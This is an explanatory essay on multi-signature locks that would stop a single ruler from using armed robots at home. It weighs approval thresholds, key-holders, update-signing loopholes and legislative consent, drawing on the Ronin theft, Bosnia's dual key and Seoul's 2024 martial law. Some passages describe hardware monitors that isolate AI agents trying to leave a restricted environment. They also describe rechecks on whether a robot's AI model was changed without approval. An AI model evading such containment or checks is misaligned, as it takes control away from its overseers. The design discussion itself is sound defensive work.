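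Suppose orders need signatures from the president, the speaker and the judge, but one engineer at the manufacturer can sign software updates alone. The engineer, or someone who threatens the engineer, can send out a version that needs only the president's signature. Every robot will install it without raising an alarm, because the update is properly signed. The speaker and the judge will then be unable to block an order by withholding their signatures.

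The real threshold is therefore the lowest one on any route to the motors:

k_real = min(k_orders, k_updates, k_keys, k_factory)

Here k_orders is the number of people needed to approve an order, k_updates the number needed to sign new software, k_keys the number needed to replace a key-holder's public key, and k_factory the number needed to load the first keys when the robot is made. If these values are 3, 1, 3 and 2, one person can defeat the lock, because one person can sign new software. Even this measure is optimistic, since it ignores whether the people all answer to the same boss.

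In Porechna, replacing a member's key itself requires authorization. The same principle for robots would require the president, the speaker and the judge to approve any update that affected the lock. However, a security flaw might need fixing overnight, and the robots would remain vulnerable to hackers until all three had approved the fix.

Putting the lock on its own small chip would reduce the conflict. The army could then update maps and cameras as usual, and the key-holders would have to approve only changes to the lock chip. That chip would handle a few functions, including the clock, the list of public keys, the permitted area and the switches for motors and weapons. The lock should also block older versions of its software, or someone could reinstall a properly signed version with a known flaw.

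This separation doesn't work for every limit. If the robot's main AI judges whether it is guarding a door or attacking people, an ordinary update or further training can change that judgment without touching the lock chip. Blycha and colleagues propose ending the machine's authority if its AI model learns something new without approval, and rechecking the model's state at intervals. These checks would reveal that the model had changed, but not whether the original model was good at telling the two tasks apart.

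### Sealed hardware

Software checks are of little use if a technician can bypass them with a wire. The usual defense is an enclosure that detects tampering and responds, for example by erasing the keys inside. Nuclear engineers applied the same thinking to their coded locks. Banks and cryptocurrency custodians already use *hardware security modules*, hardened devices that hold a key and sign with it. These show that a sealed device can enforce a rule about approvals. But a bank buys such a device to protect itself and wants the seal to hold, whereas a commander planning a coup would have physical access to the device and a strong motive to break it.

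*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious proposal for the chips that run advanced AI. Each chip and all its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt and authenticate data and, optionally, enforce rules about what the chip may do. The authors would prefer the processor to be open-source and standardized, so that outsiders could examine it.

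*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to do this. Manufacturers could build the necessary hardware into new chips or add it to existing ones, and lesser versions would change only the chip's firmware or other software. The paper focuses on large computing clusters because it is part of a series on uses that include international treaties about AI development.

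The idea could still matter for automated forces, because in a flattened chain of command one AI system may plan for hundreds of machines, and it will probably run on this kind of chip. A guarantee processor might block the command model from running on a domestic mission without the required signatures. That would give the key-holders a second lock outside the robots. It would not stop a commander who steered the robots with a simpler program on an ordinary computer.

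*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these modules "conceptual" and discusses what they could do "if realized". It recommends also pursuing offline licensing, a more modest control on chips.

One important part of the proposal, an independent processor that can cut off an AI system, is no longer just an idea. According to Blycha and colleagues, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a safety platform in September 2026 that confines AI agents to a restricted software environment. Its reference hardware monitors the agents from a separate processor and, NVIDIA says, can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave. The robotics companies Figure, Gecko Robotics and Skild AI are building with the platform's software. However, NVIDIA built the platform to help operators contain their own AI agents. A lock on a government would have to constrain the operator too, so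 the operator couldn't be allowed to rewrite its rules.

### One discovery could forge every signature

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings don't affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

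The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Those are the two most common bases for digital signatures.

A weakness of this kind would be a particularly bad common-cause failure for a robot lock. Robots carry the key-holders' public keys, and the system depends on nobody being able to work out the private keys from them. Anyone who could work them out could forge the approvals of the president, the speaker and the judge together, without bribing or threatening anyone. Raising the threshold from three to nine would make almost no difference. It isn't known whether the new discoveries make this possible for any signature scheme.

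Quantum computers do not threaten Shamir's secret sharing, because a single share contains no information about the secret. Threshold signatures are more exposed, since the most established versions rely on elliptic curves, as Porechna explains. Threshold versions of the new lattice-based signatures are still a research topic, and those of the new hash-based signatures are too slow to be practical. This is another reason to have robots count separate signatures, since each key-holder can then switch to a post-quantum key independently. Until all of them have switched, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge some of the approvals. If only the judge still uses a vulnerable key, the attacker can forge that approval and has to obtain just two others.

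New algorithms can fail as well. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. No production system was affected. A cautious designer might make each key-holder sign every order with two unrelated algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both.

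*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has urged operators of sensitive US systems to switch sooner and to build systems that can swap one algorithm for another. For a robot lock, this advice conflicts with making the root of trust unchangeable. If a public key is fixed permanently in a chip, a dishonest engineer can't replace it, but the army would have to change the chip in every robot if the key's mathematics failed. If the lock allows a swap, ordering one needs at least as many signatures as ordering the robots to act against citizens, because the power to do so is as valuable.

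## How many keys should there be, and who should hold them?

Even a cryptographically sound lock only checks that enough key-holders have approved an order. If they have, the robots will carry it out, whether the order is to guard a power station or to clear the square outside parliament. The key-holders have to judge whether the order is rightful. They can approve a wrongful order, or they can refuse or fail to answer a rightful one when lives depend on it. Requiring more approvals reduces wrongful approvals but also blocks more rightful orders.

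### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose each of n key-holders approves an order with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of them approve is

P = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly i key-holders approve.

If five key-holders would each independently approve a wrongful order with probability 0.4, the chance that exactly three approve is 10 × 0.4^3 × 0.6^2, or 23.0%. The chance is 7.7% for exactly four and 1.0% for all five. The order therefore passes 31.7% of the time if at least three must approve, and 1.0% of the time if all five must.

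Suppose each of five key-holders independently has a 0.9 probability of approving a rightful order in time. The order passes 99.1% of the time if any three must approve but only 59.0% of the time if all five must, so requiring unanimity would block about two in five rightful orders.

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often a speaker or a judge would sign such orders, and the real figures would vary by person and by order. The formula is useful for comparing rules but not for predicting what a particular lock would do.

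| Rule | Wrongful order passes | Rightful order passes in time | Wrongful order passes, with a 20% chance that the ruler controls everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 31.7% | 99.1% | 45.4% |
| 4-of-5 | 8.7% | 91.9% | 27.0% |
| 5-of-5 | 1.0% | 59.0% | 20.8% |
| 7-of-9 | 2.5% | 94.7% | 22.0% |

If there is no risk that the ruler controls keyholders, 7-of-9 is better than 4-of-5 on both counts. Adding independent people helps because their mistakes tend to cancel out.

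The last column shows what happens when the key-holders aren't independent. It assumes a 20% chance that the ruler controls all of them, in which case a wrongful order always passes. The total chance of a wrongful order passing under 3-of-5 is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.317, or 45.4%, and no threshold can bring it below 20%. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 helps more than halving the chance of control. Once the threshold is strict, though, independence matters more than extra keys. Going from 5-of-5 to 10-of-10 would reduce the total only from 20.8% to 20.0%, while halving the chance of control would reduce it to 10.9%.

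Giving the ruler one of the keys also makes wrongful orders more likely to pass. A president who wants such an order will approve it, so a 3-of-5 rule then requires only two approvals from the other four keyholders. The order passes 52.5% of the time instead of 31.7%.

### Why separate people fail together

Engineers have long known that backups can share a weakness. If ten safety devices each fail independently 1% of the time, all ten fail together about once in 10^20 trials. If 1% of each device's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, they fail together about once in 10,000 trials. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power plants, concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

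People can make the same mistake without speaking to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) discusses this in connection with Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which says that a majority of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Secret voting stops voters from influencing each other, but they may still have heard the same lying witness. If one of them is wrong, the others are then more likely to be wrong too.

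For a robot lock, the equivalent of the lying witness could be a false intelligence briefing. If the army tells every key-holder that armed infiltrators have entered the crowd, a wrongful order can look rightful. If the key-holders treat it as rightful, it passes 99.1% of the time under 3-of-5. A strict threshold helps more against deception than against control, because some deceived key-holders will still be doubtful or asleep. If the army deceives all five key-holders in a fifth of cases, a wrongful order passes 12.6% of the time under 5-of-5, compared with 20.8% if the ruler controls all five that often.

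A 2022 theft shows that a threshold can look safe even when the keys share a common cause of failure. Ronin, a network that moved cryptocurrency for players of the game Axie Infinity, required five of the nine computers that approved transfers, called validators, to agree to a withdrawal. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, a thief used stolen keys to forge two withdrawals on March 23, taking 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of the dollar-linked coin USDC. The company behind Ronin noticed six days later, when a user could not withdraw money.

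Fortune (2022) reported that the thief controlled four of Ronin's own validators and one linked to the Axie DAO, an organization associated with the game. The Axie DAO had once let Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, sign on its behalf. According to CryptoSlate, this arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody revoked the permission. A thief who got into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain all five approvals, including the Axie DAO's, which should have been the difficult one to get.

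Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine validators, which makes theft harder but lets any two of them block every withdrawal. The case applies only partly to human keyholders, since validators are computers that approve whatever carries a valid signature, and the thief was an outsider. But it would be just as easy with people to count nine separate approvals when one organization can supply five of them.

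### Which key-holders add a separate veto?

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. For a robot lock, the status quo is that the machines stay in their depot. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as the members of each body become more united.

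By this definition, nobody on a 3-of-5 panel is a veto player, because the ruler can do without any one of them. Only the panel as a whole has a veto, and any of ten trios can approve for it. A 3-of-3 lock has three veto players, so the ruler has to satisfy those particular people.

Tsebelis (2000) gives a European example of the difference in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. Until the late 1980s, any government in the Council of Ministers could in practice block a law. The Single European Act then brought qualified majority voting into use, so a single government could no longer block a law alone. Hundreds of laws followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years. The governments had also come to want a single market, so the voting rule probably doesn't explain all of the change.

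A veto adds nothing if the other veto players would already block everything its holder would block. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". If American parties were perfectly disciplined and one of them held the House, the Senate and the presidency, those three institutions would count as a single veto player. A centrist between two other veto players is also redundant, because the centrist would accept anything they both accept.

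This is a good test for a proposed list of key-holders, but the theory assumes people's preferences are fixed and doesn't cover threats. A centrist key-holder adds no new opinion but is still one more person the ruler would have to frighten. The key-holders need to have different views, and the ruler must not be able to pressure them all in the same way.

### Six questions about each key-holder

To find these shared routes, a designer can ask who appoints each key-holder, who pays them and their staff, who can dismiss them, who guards their home and family, who supplies the facts they use to decide, and who takes over if they are absent.

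The number of keys and the choice of who holds them matter mostly in combination. Five key-holders might owe their posts to five different institutions but all rely on bodyguards from the interior ministry. If the minister is part of a plot to misuse the forces, he can threaten all five with one telephone call. Gorbachev's independence as Soviet president was little use to him in 1991 once the KGB controlled the grounds of his dacha and its communication lines. Key-holders may also rely on the same source of information, which is perhaps the easiest shared dependence to miss because a joint briefing looks like good administration.

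Legislatures and courts are the obvious keyholders outside the executive, but there are other candidates. No country is known to have given any of them a key to automated forces, so the comparison below is based on how such posts usually work.

| Key-holder | Who controls the post | Reason to expect a refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Usually the leader | A coalition partner's minister answers to another party | Other ministers may lose their jobs by refusing |
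| Opposition leader | The opposition party | Stopping an abuse is politically rewarding | So is embarrassing the government |
| Regional governor | Regional voters, where governors are elected | Has separate staff, money and sometimes police | May belong to the leader's party |
| Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the state | Usually parliament | Investigating abuses is the job | Has few allies if the leader attacks the office |
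| Randomly drawn citizens | Whoever runs the lottery | The leader can't choose them in advance | Depend on officials for facts and protection |
| Foreign or international trustee | Another government or an international body | Lives beyond the reach of the leader's police | Has interests of its own |

Ministers are the weakest choice in most presidential systems, and giving keys to more of them would add little. Elected governors look better, particularly if they choose as a group which of them holds the key. The governor of the targeted region knows it best but may have caused the unrest, so a governor from elsewhere might judge more fairly.

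Choosing keyholders by lottery is the best way to prevent a president from filling the positions with friends, because no president can win over every citizen who might be picked. The president must not control the lottery, and its advantage lasts only until the draw. After that, twelve strangers with no experience of command have to judge a frightening report, perhaps in the middle of the night, with the army close by. They would need their own advisers.

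Foreign trustees are the safest from arrest, and they are the only candidates here with something close to a precedent. In August 1993, during the war in Bosnia, NATO agreed to carry out air strikes only if both its own southern commander and the commander of the UN force consented, an arrangement officials called the "dual key". According to the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), the first use of air power also needed the UN secretary-general's authorization. NATO (1994) confirmed that the NATO and UN commanders would decide jointly on targets and execution.

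The dual key did restrain the use of force, and many of those involved came to regret it. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. At a conference twenty years later, participants agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response, but they also blamed poor coordination between politicians and commanders (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015).

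Bosnian Serb forces had also put pressure on one of the key-holders, the UN. In documents that the National Security Archive published, the UN commander Rupert Smith described how they took UN personnel hostage to prevent air strikes. Two weeks after Srebrenica fell, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the secretary-general might delegate the UN's key to his envoy or his generals. That would have made decisions faster, but a general in Bosnia, whose soldiers the enemy could seize, was probably under more direct pressure than an official in New York.

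Bosnia illustrates these problems well, but it is weaker evidence of how often a domestic lock would do harm. The UN's key controlled air strikes against an army in a war, and blocking those strikes left civilians exposed. When robots are blocked at home, ordinary police are usually still available. Blocking the robots could still lead to deaths if a mob attacked a minority neighborhood and the local police joined in.

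### Many small consents

A panel of five can't replace the check that existed when hundreds of soldiers had to cooperate. *Distributed consent* comes closer by requiring approval from many people who each have little power. It addresses Amodei's concern, as The Decoder summarizes it, that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Suppose the robots need approval from 70 of 100 officers, drawn from different units and regions. With the same illustrative probabilities as before, a wrongful order would pass less than once in ten million attempts, and a rightful one would almost always pass. These figures are too good to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that huge groups become infallible untenable, since shared evidence can mislead all their members. Officers also share a career structure, and most will want to know what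 the others are doing before they refuse.

An officer willing to refuse as one of fifty may not be willing to refuse alone. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, models a contract for people in a similar position, such as professors who want to sign a controversial letter. An administrator keeps the signatures private and publishes them only if enough people sign to protect one another.

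A lock could apply the same principle to refusals. Each officer would vote using a sealed device, and the robots would receive only confirmation of whether at least 70 had approved. A president whose order failed would know that at least 31 officers had refused or not answered, but not which ones.

Cashman's work is a mathematical model, not an experiment with officers, and the gain in its worked example is modest. Under the scheme, people join once conditions reach 0.618 on the model's scale, compared with 0.643 if they have to sign openly. The model also needs a group of committed people who will sign whatever the others do, and an administrator whom everyone trusts. A dishonest administrator, or a president who supplied the voting devices, could use the scheme to collect the names of dissenters.

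Secret voting would also lose the record that separate, named signatures provide. But a list of the officers who approved also shows who didn't. One compromise would be to seal the names for several years, or until a court asks for them, though a ruler who won in the meantime could open the archive.

### Dividing the machines among commanders

Forethought's other proposal is to divide the machines among many officers, which requires no panel. A plotter must win over more officers if each one controls fewer machines.

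Suppose a country has 4,000 armed robots and lets each of 80 officers command 50. If 400 robots are enough to seize the capital, a plotter needs eight officers. With the 0.4 probability used above, about 32 would be willing. This is easier than opening a lock that needs most of its key-holders, because the plotter can use any eight willing officers and ignore the rest.

The other 72 officers still command 3,600 robots and could use them to defend parliament, whereas a speaker who withholds a key has no robots to send. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Dividing the robots therefore works best if the remaining commanders can quickly find out what is happening and have the authority to act.

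Smaller groups also make a plot harder to keep secret. If each officer the plotter approaches has a 5% chance of warning someone, the chance that all eight keep quiet is 66%. If each officer commanded only 10 robots, the plotter would need 40 officers, and the chance that all of them kept quiet would fall to 13%. These inputs are illustrative, like the earlier ones, but they suggest why limiting the force each commander controls can help even when many officers are disloyal.

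The limit has to cover transfers as well as orders, because a general who can reassign robots overnight can give them all to eight friends without breaking the rule on group size. The groups also need to be technically separate, because dividing command among eighty officers adds no protection if an attacker can take over most of the robots at once. Forethought warns that if one developer's AI systems design most military machines, they may reuse the same software, so that a few flaws would let an attacker take over the majority.

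An army would also be at some disadvantage in a foreign war if each group of 50 robots had to wait for its own human. It could combine the two approaches by letting an officer use a small group alone and requiring more approvals as the force grows. Porechna describes a similar idea for digital assets, with a threshold that rises with the value of the transaction. Someone could try to get around this by splitting one big order into many small ones, but Porechna's design can also enforce a running total, so the fortieth small order would trigger the higher threshold. For this to work, the robots would need to share an up-to-date count, and some would be out of contact.

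### Obstruction, assassination and foreign influence

An opposition leader with a key might refuse every request to make the government look helpless. Under a 5-of-5 rule, that would block every order. Under 3-of-5, rightful orders still pass 94.8% of the time if the other four each approve with probability 0.9. This is a strong argument against unanimity when party politicians hold keys. Another reason for caution, from Tsebelis, is that pressure may build to replace the government or the regime when a political system can't produce change. A lock that blocks flood relief for partisan reasons would give a ruler a popular excuse for abolishing it.

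Killing a key-holder doesn't directly help a ruler who needs approvals, because a dead key-holder can't sign. It helps rebels or a foreign enemy who want to disable the robots. They would have to kill only one key-holder if all five must approve, but three if any three of the five are enough. The ruler gains from a killing only if the replacement is more obedient, so the ruler shouldn't choose the replacement.

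A ruler must bribe k key-holders to pass an order, while a foreign enemy must bribe n − k + 1 to block one. No foreign power should therefore have influence over enough key-holders to do either. Under 3-of-5, two key-holders open to the same foreign influence could neither pass nor block an order without help. Under 4-of-5, the same two could block any order. A country that wants a foreign trustee among its key-holders needs to avoid requiring unanimity, which would give the trustee's government a veto over the country's internal security.

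### Emergencies and the exceptions they create

Delay is the most serious practical objection, and the usual remedies all make wrongful orders easier too.

Deputies improve the chance of reaching someone. If each of five key-holders has a deputy who also answers with probability 0.9, the chance of getting all five approvals for a rightful order rises from 59.0% to 95.1%. But if the president can try the deputy after the key-holder refuses, a wrongful order passes 10.7% of the time instead of 1.0%. A refusal should therefore bind the deputy, who should act only when the key-holder is unavailable.

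Someone then has to decide when a key-holder counts as unavailable. The Soviet plotters of 1991 announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and put his vice president in charge. To make a false claim of absence harder, the key-holder could name the deputy in advance, and the other key-holders could confirm the absence. The deputy's permission should also expire on a fixed date. The Ronin thief was able to get the fifth approval because a temporary permission was still in force after it was no longer needed.

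A time limit would let the leader act alone at first, but the robots would stop after, say, six hours unless the key-holders approved. That would allow a quick response to a sudden attack on a power station, but it would also give a plotter enough time to clear a square and arrest the key-holders. When the time ran out, the plotter could declare another emergency. The lock could block a second emergency order within a month, but that could leave the country without help in a second real emergency. A shorter first period and a cap on the number of robots would limit the damage with less of that risk.

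Defensive or non-lethal missions could require fewer approvals, with the full panel reserved for the gravest orders. Two approvals might be enough for carrying sandbags or protecting a hospital, while using force against people would need four. Rulers could then abuse the system by describing a mission as whichever type needs the fewest approvals. Tsebelis recounts a comparable, though entirely legal, move in France. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the right-wing government's ordinances, its parliamentary majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which did not need his agreement.

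A ruler with robots could likewise call a crackdown defensive, and even a truthful label can mislead. Unarmed robots blocking the doors of parliament would hurt nobody, but they would keep members from getting in to vote. The lower threshold therefore needs limits that don't depend on the label. Robots sent out under it could keep their weapons locked and stay away from parliament, the courts, broadcasters and the key-holders' homes. Any exception would need the full number of approvals, and so would the claim that there is an emergency.

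## Could a legislature hold one of the keys?

The German government needs parliament's consent before soldiers take part in an armed operation abroad. It doesn't need prior consent to send the army against armed insurgents inside Germany, even though that use of force is more dangerous to German democracy. Either chamber of parliament can, however, make it stop.

A lock on automated force could copy either arrangement. The choice matters more for a legislature than for a judge or a minister, because a legislature usually has to gather hundreds of people in a known place. A ruler who blocks the entrance stops the legislature from voting either to approve an operation or to end one.

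### Germany's two rules

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided in 1994 that the government needs approval from the Bundestag, the elected chamber, for military deployments abroad, normally in advance. A 2005 statute lists what the government's request must state, including the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, the duration and the expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. A consent requirement for automated forces could use much the same list, which already covers place, time and size.

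The exceptions would matter more with machines. For minor deployments, consent counts as given unless a parliamentary group or 5% of the members ask for a debate within seven days. In imminent danger, the government may act first and seek consent afterward. In 2011 it sent armed soldiers to evacuate people from Libya without a vote. The court ruled that the government did not have to seek approval afterward, because the operation had ended before the Bundestag could consider it. Such an exception is reasonable for a rescue, but robots could also clear a square before most parliaments could meet. The statute also defines a deployment as one that involves soldiers, so lawyers could argue over whether a mission by machines alone counts.

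A parliamentary majority is not very independent of the government. In November 2001, German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on sending troops to the war in Afghanistan with a vote of confidence. Coalition members who opposed the mission could reject it only by bringing down their own government. Schröder won with 336 votes, two more than he needed.

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, allows the government to use the army in an internal emergency to help the police protect civilian property and fight organized armed insurgents. The government may do this only if there is an imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the country or one of its states, the state concerned is unwilling or unable to deal with the danger, and the police are too weak. The army must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber of the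 state governments, demands it.

Giving the Bundesrat this power adds protection because the state governments represented there often include the chancellor's opponents, whereas a chancellor usually has a majority in the Bundestag. No German government is known to have used the army under this rule, so the rule offers no evidence of how fast either chamber would act or whether commanders would obey a chamber over the chancellor.

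### Seoul, December 3–4, 2024

South Korea's National Assembly has used a similar power while soldiers were in the building. The president can declare martial law without the Assembly's approval but must lift it if a majority of all its members asks, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Unanimously Passes Martial Law Lift Proposal*.

President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the Assembly, declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. on December 3. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, about 1,900 police blocked the way into the Assembly, and some members climbed the walls. At 11:25 the army chief became martial law commander, and the military soon announced a decree banning the Assembly's activities. More than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight.

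By then over 150 of the 300 members had reached the Assembly, though many struggled to get into the chamber, according to the Associated Press report *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024). Yoon thought there was still time to prevent a vote. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told the commander of the army's special forces, among others, to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there", as translated in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. Assembly staff sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026), one security officer said he had held on to two soldiers as they pushed past.

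At around 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law (Son, 2024, *South Korean President Yoon declares end to martial law after six-hour chaos*). Some belonged to Yoon's own party. Troops began leaving within minutes, but the decree stayed in force because the president had to lift it. Members of the largest party said they would stay in the chamber until he did, according to KSL's *South Korea lifts president's martial law decree after lawmakers vote against it*. Yoon agreed to lift the decree in a second television address, and martial law formally ended at about 4:30 a.m., roughly three and a half hours after the vote.

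The Constitutional Court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Others did more of what Yoon wanted. Some soldiers broke windows to get in, and the national police chief, whom Yoon called six times, ordered a complete blockade.

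Yoon says he sent the troops only to keep order, the Milwaukee Independent reported. Officers who might face prosecution also had a reason to describe themselves as reluctant. But special forces entered the building where the members were meeting and did not drag any of them out, which supports the officers' account.

### The same night with machines

Suppose Yoon had sent 200 armed robots that obeyed only him. They would not have hesitated over the order to drag people out, and they might well have emptied the chamber before the vote. Even if the members had managed to vote, the robots would not have left, and Yoon would still have commanded them for the next three and a half hours, with his opponents gathered in one room. The vote would have shown the police, the courts and the public that he had to lift martial law, but the members could only have hoped that this was enough.

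Robots that checked for a vote to end martial law would have stopped at 1 a.m., without waiting for Yoon. But the robots could have prevented the Assembly from holding that vote. The motion needed 151 votes and got 190, so keeping out another 40 members would have blocked it. If a legislature can only end an operation, the lock also needs a rule that keeps the machines away from the legislature's building and members.

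If the robots had needed the Assembly's approval before they started, they would have stayed in their depots, and Yoon would have kept them there by blocking the Assembly. He would still have had the police and any human soldiers willing to go, so he would have been in about the same position as in 2024. The drawback is that the robots would also have stayed in their depots during a real uprising until 151 members had voted to approve their use.

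### What South Korea has changed

In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act. Nobody may obstruct members entering the Assembly, and soldiers and police may not enter without the speaker's approval, according to the BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Attempts to Trample the National Assembly with Military Boots* adds that the government must give the Assembly the minutes of the Cabinet meeting on martial law, and that detained members have a right to attend the vote to lift it.

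These changes make it easier for the Assembly to end martial law but do not require its approval. They also depend on soldiers and police obeying the new law rather than the president. A designer could build the ban on entry into robots by making them stay out of a zone around the Assembly unless they have the speaker's signature. That would give the speaker a real key, though the speaker was one of 14 people the defense minister wanted to locate that night for possible arrest.

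A proposed constitutional amendment went further. Martial law would have lapsed at once if the Assembly voted against it or failed to approve it within 48 hours, so a blockade that kept the Assembly from voting would have ended the decree instead of prolonging it. The amendment needed 191 votes out of 286, but the speaker withdrew it after the conservative opposition boycotted the first vote and threatened to filibuster the second (Reuters, *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*). In November 2026 a new speaker said the Assembly would lead another revision (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*). On the second anniversary of the decree, President Lee Jae Myung again promised safeguards, including constitutional change (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial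 law anniv*).

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 another court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the Seoul High Court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). A former justice minister also received a prison sentence for taking steps to detain political figures.

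In July 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon, who had denied Cabinet members their right to deliberate on martial law and then falsified the proclamation to hide this (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). A leader can act first and add the missing consent to a paper document later, but not if a machine has to check the ministers' signatures before it moves.

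In the other case, Yoon was convicted of covertly sending drones over Pyongyang. An appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Prosecutors said he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Most proposals for locks make an exception for foreign attack, which gives a leader a reason to provoke one.

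### Congress has already said yes

In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorized it. The ban now also covers the other main services, but not the National Guard under a governor's command. The Insurrection Act creates a large exception. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or without a request if, for example, the president decides that unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.

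Under the Insurrection Act, Congress does not vote on individual deployments, and the law sets no deadline. In *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, Goitein (2022) calls the law vague and rarely used, and says it gives the president broad but not unlimited power. In effect, Congress approved future deployments long ago, without knowing where they would be or who would order them.

Lawmakers were more careful in 1792, when they let the president bring in militia from other states only if Congress was not in session, and keep using them only until thirty days after its next session began.

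The main Senate reform bill, *S. 2070* (2025), would bring back a deadline. The president would have to consult Congress before using the act and get its approval to continue beyond seven days, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal, Padilla and Schiff introduce legislation to limit unchecked presidential authority*). BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, says each approval would extend the deployment by 14 days. A House bill, the CIVIL Act, would end the authority after 14 days unless Congress extended it, according to Representative Omar's office. The Senate bill went to the Armed Services Committee in June 2025 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

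Some lawyers want deeper changes. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes a single modern statute with enforceable limits. *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference* (Braver, 2026) would remove obstruction of the law as a ground for sending troops. Narrower grounds would help honest officers, but a machine that can't judge whether a ground applies could still check whether a deadline has passed.

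| Rule | Who can start | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| German deployment abroad | The government, once the Bundestag approves | Troops stay at home, except in emergencies and some minor missions |
| German internal emergency | The government | The deployment continues |
| South Korean martial law | The president, after the Cabinet deliberates | Martial law continues |
| South Korea's failed amendment | The president | Martial law lapses after 48 hours |
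| Insurrection Act | The president | The deployment continues |
| S. 2070 | The president, after consulting Congress | The deployment ends after seven days |

Seven days is a sensible limit for soldiers who need time to travel and set up camp. But Yoon's martial law lasted only six hours, and a president with robots could complete an operation long before Congress had to vote. Automated force would therefore need a much shorter deadline or approval in advance. Like the bill on nuclear first use, the Senate bill would change only the law, so Congress would also have to build the deadline into the machines' permissions.

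### Why Congress can't copy the Bundesrat

The simplest American reform would let either chamber of Congress order the troops home, as in Germany. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* almost certainly rules this out. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the country. The House of Representatives then reversed that decision by passing a resolution on its own, under a statute that let either chamber do so. The Court ruled 7 to 2 that the House could not do this, because when Congress changes people's legal rights or duties, both chambers must pass the measure and the president must have the chance to veto it.

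Congress would therefore need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end a deployment over the president's objection, so a president with the support of 34 senators could keep the troops in place.

Requiring Congress's approval in advance avoids this problem. If a statute allowed robots to be used domestically only after a joint resolution, both chambers would have to pass the resolution and send it to the president, and presidents rarely veto powers they want. The Constitution therefore makes it hard for Congress to keep the power to stop a deployment, but Congress can still withhold consent beforehand, which is the stronger check.

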